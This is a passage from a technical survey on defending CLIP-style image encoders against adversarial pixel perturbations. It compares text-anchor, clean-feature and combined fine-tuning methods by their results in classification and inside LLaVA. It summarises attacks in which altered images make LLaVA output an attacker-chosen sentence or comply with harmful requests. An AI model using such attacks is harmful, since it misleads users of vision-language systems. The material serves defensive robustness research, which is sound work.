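# Matching adversarial image features to a text or second-sensor anchor

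## The problem and the idea of an anchor

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature, a vector of several hundred numbers that other software uses instead of the pixels. A classifier compares the feature with class names. A vision-language model such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images in text, gets all its information about the picture from such features. In an adversarial attack, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that moves the feature to the wrong place, and this causes errors in everything that depends on the encoder.

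Anchoring defences train or correct an image encoder so that its features for both clean and attacked images match a fixed point from outside the image. This anchor is usually the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a dog", and sometimes the embedding of another sensor's recording of the same scene. The main alternative, clean-feature matching, needs only the image. It pulls the attacked image's feature back to the feature that the original encoder gave the unaltered image.

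### How CLIP compares images with texts

Text anchors depend on encoders that place images and texts in the same space, and the standard one is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, so we can compare a picture with a sentence using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

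The training used a contrastive loss. Take a batch of N pairs, with image features u₁ to u_N and text embeddings v₁ to v_N. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

and it is small only when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the other texts in the batch. CLIP averages this with the same loss computed from text to image. The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in cosine counts. It started at 0.07 and training adjusted it from there, down to a floor of 0.01. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each image had 32,767 wrong texts to stay away from.

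CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image feature. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. The text embeddings are the same for every image, so an attacker who can move the image feature close enough to a wrong class's embedding can make the model choose that class.

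### How a small pixel change moves a feature

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known account of why tiny changes are enough to fool a network. Suppose one number in the network's output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can raise the sum by ε·m·n by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though ε stays the same.

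A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a weighted sum of these values has weights with an average size of 0.001, an attacker who may move each value by 2/255 of its range can raise the sum by about 1.2. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the sum by a few thousandths.

Close to any one image, an encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) writes this as a first-order expansion, f(x+δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)·δ, where f(x) is the feature of image x, δ is a small change to the image, and the Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each number in the feature changes with each pixel. Most small changes barely move the feature. The attacker looks for one that moves it far toward a wrong class text.

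*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces that a network passes through between a normal image and its adversarial version, and found more of them along the attack direction than along random ones. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that both images lie on the same linear piece. The argument that many small changes add up still explains why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but it describes the path of an attack poorly, which is one reason practical attacks recompute the gradient at every step.

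### Attacks and adversarial training

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value. Ordinary images store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of up to four levels in either direction. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, but says a user who looks closely could notice something at 4/255.

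Three attacks recur in this literature:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and after each step clips the image back into the budget.
- APGD, or Auto-PGD, does the same but sets its own step size. It halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far.
- AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD with different losses, a further gradient-based attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

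The choice of attack affects measured robust accuracy a good deal. PGD with a badly chosen step size can fail against an easily fooled model, making it look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. Robust accuracy measured with plain PGD is therefore better read as an upper limit on the true value.

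The usual defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in min-max form:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack, in practice PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same method to an existing encoder such as CLIP. The formula does not specify the loss L, so L can be defined using a target for the adversarial feature.

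Without such training, CLIP has almost no resistance. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the accuracy of the ViT-L/14 version, the one inside LLaVA, at 74.9% on clean ImageNet images and 0.0% under attack at a budget of 2/255. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *AGFT* that even at 1/255, a single brightness level, PGD cuts a smaller CLIP model's average accuracy over 15 datasets from 66.20% to 6.24%.

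The failure carries over to vision-language models. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images so that LLaVA would output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as false advice to sell one's stocks. At 2/255, the attack worked on all 25 images for each of six target sentences. The attacker may not need access to LLaVA. Images altered at 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo, a different model built on the same CLIP encoder, lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5.

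### Encoders for several sensors

Using data from another sensor as an anchor requires a shared space that covers more than images and text. Most of the examples come from two systems with different central modalities.

Meta's *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) uses images as the anchor. It freezes the image and text encoders of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and trains new encoders for audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings, using the contrastive loss on natural pairs such as a video frame and its soundtrack. Training never paired audio with text, but the two still ended up aligned because each had been aligned with images. ImageBind sorted recordings into 50 sound classes by the class names with 66.9% accuracy, where guessing gives under 3%.

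*LanguageBind* (2023) uses text as the anchor. Zhu, Lin and colleagues froze the text encoder and trained encoders for video, infrared, depth and audio directly against it, again with the contrastive loss. The training set holds 10 million pairs, with three million each for video, infrared and depth, and one million for audio. They generated the infrared and depth images from video frames with other neural networks, because no large captioned collections of real ones exist.

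A defence that retrains the image encoder depends on which encoder serves as the reference for the others. LanguageBind uses a frozen text encoder, so retraining the image encoder does not change the reference. ImageBind uses the image encoder itself, so retraining it risks breaking the match with the sensors that Girdhar and colleagues fitted to it.

Neither design protects against attack. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports AutoAttack results for both, and for UniBind, a related encoder that uses language-model descriptions to fix a central point for each class. The tests used subsets of the test data, with 2,000 images for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

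| Undefended encoder | Input under attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | Images (ImageNet) | 75.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| ImageBind | Images (ImageNet) | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| UniBind | Images (ImageNet) | 82.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| LanguageBind | Video (MSR-VTT) | 43.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LanguageBind | Thermal (LLVIP) | 80.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
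| LanguageBind | Audio (ESC-50) | 94.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The thermal result is worse than it looks because that test has only two classes, person and background. Random guessing would score 50%, so an accuracy of 18.3% means that the attack reverses most answers. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) measured LanguageBind on different samples of the same four datasets and found somewhat higher accuracy with the same pattern. Image accuracy fell from 74.07% to 2.84% at 4/255, and audio accuracy fell from 94.75% to 14.25%. The audio and thermal results also show that a second sensor's embedding is a safe anchor only if the attacker cannot reach that sensor too.

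### Three targets for an adversarial feature

Someone who fine-tunes an encoder on attacked images has to decide where the features of those images should go. The literature offers three answers.

One possible anchor is the clean feature of the same image, which a frozen copy of the original encoder computes from the unaltered picture. Training minimises the distance between this clean feature and the adversarial one. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, uses this anchor, which needs no labels or captions. However, this approach also copies the original encoder's mistakes. Even the best CLIP model misclassifies nearly a quarter of ImageNet, and for those pictures the clean feature is already closest to the text for a wrong class.

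A *text anchor* is the embedding of the correct class name or caption. Training moves the adversarial feature towards this anchor and, in most versions, away from the text embeddings of other classes. TeCoA, the earliest method of this kind for CLIP, uses ImageNet's class names. If the label is correct, the anchor is correct even when the clean feature is wrong. However, someone has to supply the label and the list of texts.

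The anchor can be the fixed embedding of a recording of the same scene from another sensor, such as a thermal camera or microphone. No one has to write a description, but the method requires paired recordings and a sensor whose embedding lies in a useful part of the embedding space.

Combinations are common. Lu's RLBind, for instance, begins with clean-feature matching and then adds text anchors.

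### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the targets differ. Every vector has length 1, so only its angle matters. The "dog" anchor is at 0° and the "cat" anchor is at about 53.13°, the direction of the vector (0.6, 0.8). The encoder chooses the anchor that has the higher cosine similarity with the image feature, so the boundary between the two classes is halfway, near 26.6°. The clean feature of a dog photo is at 20°, about 6.6° inside the boundary, so the encoder classifies it correctly.

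Suppose one attack turns the feature by +10° and another turns it by −10°. The text-anchor loss in the table is the contrastive loss above, computed with two texts, of which "dog" is the correct one, and CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07.

| Feature | Cosine to "dog" | Cosine to "cat" | Answer | Squared distance from clean feature | Text-anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° (clean) | 0.940 | 0.837 | dog | 0 | 0.21 |
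| 30° (+10°) | 0.866 | 0.920 | cat | 0.030 | 1.15 |
| 10° (−10°) | 0.985 | 0.730 | dog | 0.030 | 0.03 |

The +10° shift changes the answer, while the −10° shift makes the correct answer more secure. Clean-feature matching penalises both shifts by 0.030, but the text-anchor loss is more than forty times larger for the +10° shift than for the −10° shift.

This also affects which attacks the encoder is trained on. Under clean-feature matching, the inner maximum in the min-max formula is the largest displacement. If the pixels allow −12° on one side and +10° on the other, the attack produces the −12° shift, and the update then corrects a shift that was harmless. With text anchors, the attack always moves the feature toward the "cat" side.

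A sensor anchor can help or hurt. If a thermal picture of the same dog has its embedding at 5°, the harmful shift ends up 25° from it and the harmless one 5°, so training moves the photo's embedding towards "dog". If the thermal embedding is at 35°, on the "cat" side of the boundary, the distances swap and training moves the photo's embedding towards "cat".

Real features can move in hundreds of directions, and the targets differ in which movements they penalise. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) derives these directions for clean-feature matching and for a softer variant of the text anchor, in which the adversarial image must match the original model's probabilities over a list of texts. Clean-feature matching puts equal weight on every direction, whereas probability matching puts weight only on the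 lines that join pairs of texts in the list, and most on pairs that the original model already found plausible for that image. In the example, a shift at right angles to the plane of "dog" and "cat" lowers both cosines by the same proportion, so clean-feature matching penalises it even though it doesn't change the answer.

That can be a reason to prefer clean-feature matching. Suppose the dog in the photo is a terrier, and a later user adds the class "terrier" with its anchor at 30°. The clean feature at 20° is now classified as "terrier". The shift of −10°, which training with the dog and cat anchors favored, moves the feature to 10°, across the new boundary at 15°, and changes the classification to "dog". Training against only "dog" and "cat" doesn't teach the encoder to resist that shift, and nobody can list in advance all the texts that users will compare with a general-purpose encoder's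 features.

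## Choosing the target: the label's text or the original clean feature

The first robust version of CLIP was trained using a fixed list of 1,000 class names. The method that later outperformed it used the original clean features as its target, with no text. Several newer methods combine the two targets, and the best of them outperform methods that use only one.

### TeCoA: training toward the class name

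Standard adversarial training destroys most of CLIP's ability to classify images zero-shot, that is, on classes or datasets outside the fine-tuning. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) set out to solve this problem in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. The standard method represents classes only as numbers and doesn't use the text encoder. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for models like CLIP, attributes the damage to this omission. Nothing in the loss keeps an image's feature close to the embedding of the matching text, so images and text stop lining up in the shared space.

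Their method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), puts the texts back into the loss:

1. Before training, the frozen text encoder turns the 1,000 ImageNet class names into 1,000 text anchors.
2. For each training image, PGD searches within the perturbation budget for the attacked image z that most increases CLIP's contrastive loss, with the 1,000 anchors in place of the captions in a batch. For a fixed list of classes, the usual name for this loss is cross-entropy.
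3. A training step changes the image encoder's weights to reduce the same loss on z.

The loss pushes the adversarial feature hardest away from the wrong anchors that the encoder currently finds most likely.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) lists TeCoA's original settings as a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps per image and ten passes over the training set, which is light by later standards. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from TeCoA with ten PGD steps, two passes and a different optimiser. Comparing other methods with a poorly trained TeCoA makes them look better than they are.

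Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, published these averages for ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, in percent:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 6.57 |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 18.49 | 10.62 |
| TeCoA with visual prompt tuning | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| TeCoA with full fine-tuning | 55.97 | 38.18 |

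The best TeCoA model gained over 31 points of robust accuracy on average across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, but lost nearly nine points of clean accuracy. The result held up in 2026, when Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA with a perturbation budget of 1/255, attacked it with two versions of APGD at the same budget, and measured 38.43% robust and 56.31% clean accuracy.

One TeCoA row uses full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights of the image encoder. The other uses visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns extra inputs, such as a pattern added to every picture. Mao and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better than prompt tuning when text guides the training, but worse without text. This is probably because full fine-tuning can change the encoder enough to ruin the match between images and texts unless the loss preserves it. A prompt has far fewer parameters,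 so tuning it can't damage the match as much, but it can't help as much either.

### FARE: training toward the clean feature

Schlarmann and colleagues raised two objections to TeCoA in 2024. First, it trains with only the 1,000 ImageNet texts, so it can badly distort how images relate to any other text. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature. Training could double the length of one image's feature and halve another's without changing the loss, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use features with their lengths intact.

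Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original image encoder and trains the new encoder f to minimise

L(x) = max over |z − x| ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀(x) is the clean feature, and PGD searches for the attacked image z whose feature is farthest from it. Because z can also be the unaltered image, a small loss also means that clean images keep almost the same features, including their lengths. A FARE encoder can therefore replace the original one in LLaVA without retraining the language model.

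The fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Measuring distance by summing absolute differences instead of squared ones gave nearly identical results. The learning rate mattered more. For a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255, a rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 29.6% to 34.2% under attack at 2/255, but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate because they wanted to change CLIP as little as possible.

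### The cosine inequality

FARE never looks at a text, so it needs some reason to expect that zero-shot classification will survive. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that, for every text embedding t,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / max(‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖)

The proof uses the fact that a cosine is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1. The difference between the two cosines is therefore the inner product of the scaled text embedding with the gap between the two scaled image features, and it cannot exceed the length of that gap. The length of the gap is at most the distance between the original features plus the difference in their lengths, all divided by the length of either feature. The difference in lengths matters because features of different lengths are scaled by different factors. It is never more than the distance between the features, so the sum is at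 most twice that distance. The inequality divides by the length of the longer feature because that gives the smaller bound.

The text t does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound covers all texts, including ones not considered during training. If the longer feature has length 10 and the two features are 0.5 apart, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. A text that originally led the runner-up by more than 0.2 therefore still has the highest cosine. The proof doesn't require the two features to come from the same picture, so the bound also applies to an adversarial feature and the clean one.

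The guarantee is weak at the distances that training reaches. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with FARE at 2/255 and measured an average squared distance of 0.194 between clean and adversarial features, after scaling both to length 1. The typical distance is about 0.44, so a cosine could in principle move by that much. That is a large change for CLIP, because at a temperature of 0.01, a lead of only 0.05 in cosine makes one text about 150 times as probable as another. Under attack, the FARE encoder kept 39.7% of the answers that the original model got right on clean images.

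A method can also keep those answers while moving features farther. AGFT, which trains toward the original model's softened class probabilities, moved features three times as far by the same squared measure (0.613) and kept 45.0% of the correct answers. TeCoA moved them by 0.476 and kept 34.5%. The direction of the movement matters a lot, and the inequality doesn't account for it.

### Zero-shot classification, head to head

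Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet with the same settings, using ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model inside LLaVA. They then attacked the trained models with two versions of APGD. In the table, brackets show the training budget, and all values are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
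| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet's labels, easily beats FARE on ImageNet. When trained at 2/255, it even has higher clean accuracy there than the original CLIP. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher, and the two methods have similar robust accuracy in most comparisons. However, TeCoA's robust accuracy is 6.5 points higher when both are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255. FARE's advantage in classification was therefore mainly that it reduced clean accuracy less.

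TeCoA reduces clean accuracy most on datasets whose classes are least like ImageNet's. On a dataset of car models, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA and to 70.5% with FARE, both trained at 2/255. On flower species, it fell from 79.2% to 51.8% with TeCoA and to 70.6% with FARE. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, TeCoA lost only about one point. This pattern fits the objection about the fixed list of texts, because the ImageNet loss rewards an encoder for separating sports cars from minivans but not for separating one manufacturer's saloons from another's.

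### Inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues next swapped the new encoders into two vision-language models without retraining anything else. They tested the models on two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two sets of questions about images, VQAv2 and TextVQA. The captioning metric is CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100, and the question-answering metric is percent accuracy. The table shows the average of the four scores, which is useful for ranking encoders but has no natural unit.

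| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

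In LLaVA, FARE beats TeCoA by nearly ten points on clean images and by one to five points under attack when both are trained with the same perturbation budget. The same comparison in OpenFlamingo also favors FARE, except when both are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255.

TeCoA and FARE did about equally well at stopping an attacker from dictating LLaVA's output. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none of the targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded, even with 10,000 attack steps per image. With the encoders trained at 2/255, 3.3% of those attacks succeeded against TeCoA and 2.0% against FARE. But LLaVA's output when an attack failed could differ between the two encoders. Given an attacked photo of a yellow train, LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder described a yellow bus at a gas station, while LLaVA with the FARE encoder described a yellow train on the tracks.

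TeCoA also made LLaVA report more objects that were not in the picture. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE, which reflects both missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 72.2 with TeCoA and to 76.3 with FARE, both trained at 4/255.

TeCoA and FARE protected LLaVA about equally well against images altered to elicit harmful answers. At 16/255, four times the training budget, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder, 14 using TeCoA and 15 using FARE. With unaltered images it complied with 12 to 14, so the robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this evaluation is preliminary and that stronger attacks may do better.

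### Why label text costs more on captions and questions

A class name omits most of what is in a picture. The TeCoA loss is low once the feature is much closer to "train" than to the other 999 names, so information about the train's colour, the number of carriages or the writing on its side can disappear without raising the loss. Captioning models need this information, even though it isn't needed for classification. TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in images, shows one of the largest drops in accuracy. LLaVA's clean accuracy on it fell from 37.1% to 24.1% with TeCoA trained at 2/255, and to 31.9% with FARE.

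Feature length may add to the problem, as Schlarmann and colleagues argued, because LLaVA's language model was trained on features of the original lengths. However, newer evidence suggests that length is the smaller part of the problem. Textual Response-Aware Guidance (TRAG), the 2026 method of Cui and colleagues, scales all features to length 1 before comparing them, so it does not constrain their original length. In their tests, LLaVA scored 116.2 on clean COCO images with a TRAG encoder, slightly above the 115.7 it scored with FARE.

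The cosine inequality explains less about FARE's protection for LLaVA than for classification. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and produces one output for each patch, plus a summary output called the class token. The FARE loss covers only the class token, but LLaVA reads the patch outputs from the layer before the last, so the inequality gives no guarantee about the outputs LLaVA uses. FARE still protects them, and early experiments that included all the outputs in the loss used more memory and computation without improving the results.

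### PMG-AFT: adding the original model's answers to the label

By early 2024 there was already an attempt to get the benefits of both targets. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, blamed TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy on overfitting to the fine-tuning dataset. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to the TeCoA loss:

L = L_robust + α·L_general + β·L_clean

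- L_robust is TeCoA's cross-entropy between the attacked image and the correct class text.
- L_general compares the class probabilities of the fine-tuned model with those of the frozen original model, both computed on the attacked image.
- L_clean compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the attacked image with its own probabilities for the clean image.

Both comparisons use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. Setting both α and β to 1 gave the best results. The method has a similar aim to FARE, but it matches probabilities over a list of class texts, so the list still limits what the method can protect.

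Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, and tested it on 16 datasets with PGD at 1/255. They added the terms one at a time:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L_robust only (TeCoA) | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| L_robust + L_general | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| All three terms | 55.72 | 32.04 |

Matching the original model's predictions recovered 11 points of clean accuracy but added little robustness. Most of the robustness gain came from matching the fine-tuned model's predictions on clean and attacked images, which lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. L_general probably added little robustness partly because its reference is the frozen original model's prediction on the attacked image. At the start of training, the frozen model is identical to the model under attack, so its predictions are often wrong, and in those cases L_general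 opposes L_robust.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the comparison of probabilities in L_general with a squared-error-type distance between features, clean accuracy fell to 38.32% and robust accuracy to 22.90%, both below TeCoA. This seems to contradict FARE, but L_general takes its reference from the attacked image, whereas FARE takes it from the clean image. Copying the features that a vulnerable encoder gives to attacked images is presumably a bad idea, so the result is weak evidence about copying its clean features.

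PGD overstated the robustness of all these models. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, PMG-AFT's robust accuracy dropped from 31.95% to 17.91%, TeCoA's from 26.96% to 10.33%, and the original CLIP's from 17.38% to 1.74%. The ranking stayed the same, and PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA grew. On TinyImageNet itself, TeCoA remained ahead of PMG-AFT under PGD, with 19.33% against 14.84%.

### The 2026 comparison

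Cui and colleagues compared these methods again in October 2026, along with newer ones. They fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 encoders in the table on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and attacked them at the same budget. The classification columns are average accuracies in percent over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The captioning columns are CIDEr scores for LLaVA on COCO, and the last one gives scores under an ensemble of attacks.

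| Method | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 64.1 | 40.0 | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 63.9 | 43.4 | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| AGFT | 67.4 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| FARE | 69.1 | 45.0 | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| TRAG | 70.8 | 49.5 | 116.2 | 73.5 |

PMG-AFT and AGFT are more robust than TeCoA in classification, and AGFT even beats FARE. Inside LLaVA, both perform about as well as TeCoA or worse. They preserve the original model's probabilities over class names, but a captioning model needs much more than those probabilities. The two methods that limit how far the feature itself moves do far better on captions.

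The 30-point gap between TeCoA and FARE on attacked captions is much wider than the nine-point gap that Schlarmann and colleagues found in 2024. Some of the difference may come from training, since Cui and colleagues used each method's own settings, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used the same improved settings for both. The same method did better in both studies, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

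TRAG combines the two targets. It keeps the TeCoA loss and adds a penalty of the form ΔᵀMΔ, where Δ is the difference between the adversarial feature and the original clean feature, and M is a matrix that sets how much movement costs in each direction. With the identity matrix as M, the penalty would be ordinary clean-feature matching. TRAG builds M from the text encoder in three steps:

1. For each ImageNet class name, it measures how the text embedding moves when the numbers that represent the words change slightly.
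2. Directions in which the text embedding moves easily get a heavier penalty, on the assumption that they correspond to changes of meaning.
3. For each image, it averages the resulting matrices, with more weight on class names that the original CLIP considers a good match for the clean picture.

The aim is to protect meanings near the known class names without listing them. An ablation on ViT-B/32 suggests that most of the gain comes from simply combining the label text with clean-feature matching. With ordinary clean-feature matching in place of the special matrix, the method reached 58.69% clean and 34.44% robust accuracy, compared with 59.60% and 35.09% for the full version. FARE alone reached 57.09% and 29.34%, and TeCoA alone 49.20% and 26.33%. Adding the label text to clean-feature matching therefore seems to raise robust accuracy by about five points, although the training settings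 of these methods also differ.

### Captions in place of class names

Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning (DAFT) mixes the targets in a different way, with vision-language models in mind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, include several of the people behind PMG-AFT. They replaced the class name with a full caption of the picture and used FARE's distance to the clean feature as the other half of the loss:

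L = max( cos(f(z), t⁻) − cos(f(z), t⁺) + a, 0 ) + γ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

Here t⁺ is the embedding of the image's own caption, and t⁻ is the embedding of the other caption in the batch that lies closest to the adversarial feature. The caption term drops to zero once the adversarial feature is closer to t⁺ than to t⁻ by the margin a. The margin is 0.2, and γ, the weight of the clean-feature term, is 0.5. The attack during training maximises the whole loss, so it pushes the image's feature away from the clean feature and towards a wrong caption.

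They trained ViT-L/14 at 4/255 on COCO and trained the older methods on the same images. The next table gives average accuracy over 11 classification datasets, average CIDEr over two captioning datasets, and average accuracy over four question-answering datasets. The last three columns show results under attack at 2/255.

| Method | Classification, clean | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Classification, attacked | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked |
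|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 82.7 | 48.1 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 80.8 | 47.5 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |

DAFT is one to two points more accurate than FARE under attack and one to two points less accurate on clean images. These differences are small but consistent across all three tasks, and the gains under attack also appear at 4/255. Training with captions alone, without the clean-feature term, did worse than either method, with accuracy under attack of 33.7% on classification and 24.2% on questions. The clean feature contributes most of DAFT's robustness, and the caption adds a little more.

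It is harder to tell from this work how much better captions are than class labels. Wang and colleagues report that replacing DAFT's captions with category labels lowers attacked classification accuracy from 38.9% to 26.5%. However, all three scores for this variant are identical to those they report for PMG-AFT, so it may differ from DAFT in more than the captions. Their test of the wrong caption t⁻ is also puzzling. Choosing the least similar caption in the batch instead of the most similar one left almost no robustness (0.2% in classification). An easy wrong caption makes the caption term useless, but the clean-feature term, if that run included it, should still have kept accuracy near FARE's 37.7%.

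### Which target suits which use

Matching to label text works poorly without good labels. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, and its pictures often contain several at once. The TeCoA encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 4/255 identified the car model correctly in 37.9% of clean images, compared with 20.3% for the one that Wang and colleagues trained on COCO at the same budget. FARE's accuracy was 63.8% after training on ImageNet and only slightly lower, 61.9%, after training on COCO. Clean-feature matching is therefore the better choice for a large collection of unlabelled or poorly labelled pictures.

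When the labels are good, the choice depends on what the encoder is for. If it will only sort pictures into a known list of classes, TeCoA is still a strong and simple option, with 62.3% on attacked ImageNet images against 46.1% for FARE. An encoder for a vision-language model, or for users who will supply their own texts, needs the clean feature in its loss. Label text can then be added, which adds little computing time: on two consumer graphics cards, fine-tuning ViT-B/32 took 3.0 hours with FARE, 4.1 with either TeCoA or TRAG, and 6.2 with PMG-AFT.

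Clean accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows. Cui and colleagues trained and attacked ViT-B/32 at several budgets and averaged the results over the same 16 datasets. The original model's clean accuracy was 65.6%. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3 / 38.4 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 37.5 / 14.0 |
| FARE | 61.9 / 38.7 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 47.7 / 17.9 |
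| TRAG | 63.7 / 44.4 | 59.6 / 35.1 | 54.6 / 22.2 |

For a user who can lose only two or three points of clean accuracy, TRAG at 1/255 is the only option among these three methods. At 4/255, TeCoA loses 28 points, FARE 18, and TRAG 11. Increasing the weight on TRAG's clean-feature penalty raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, so users can adjust the trade-off without changing the perturbation budget.

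## Spacing text anchors far enough apart

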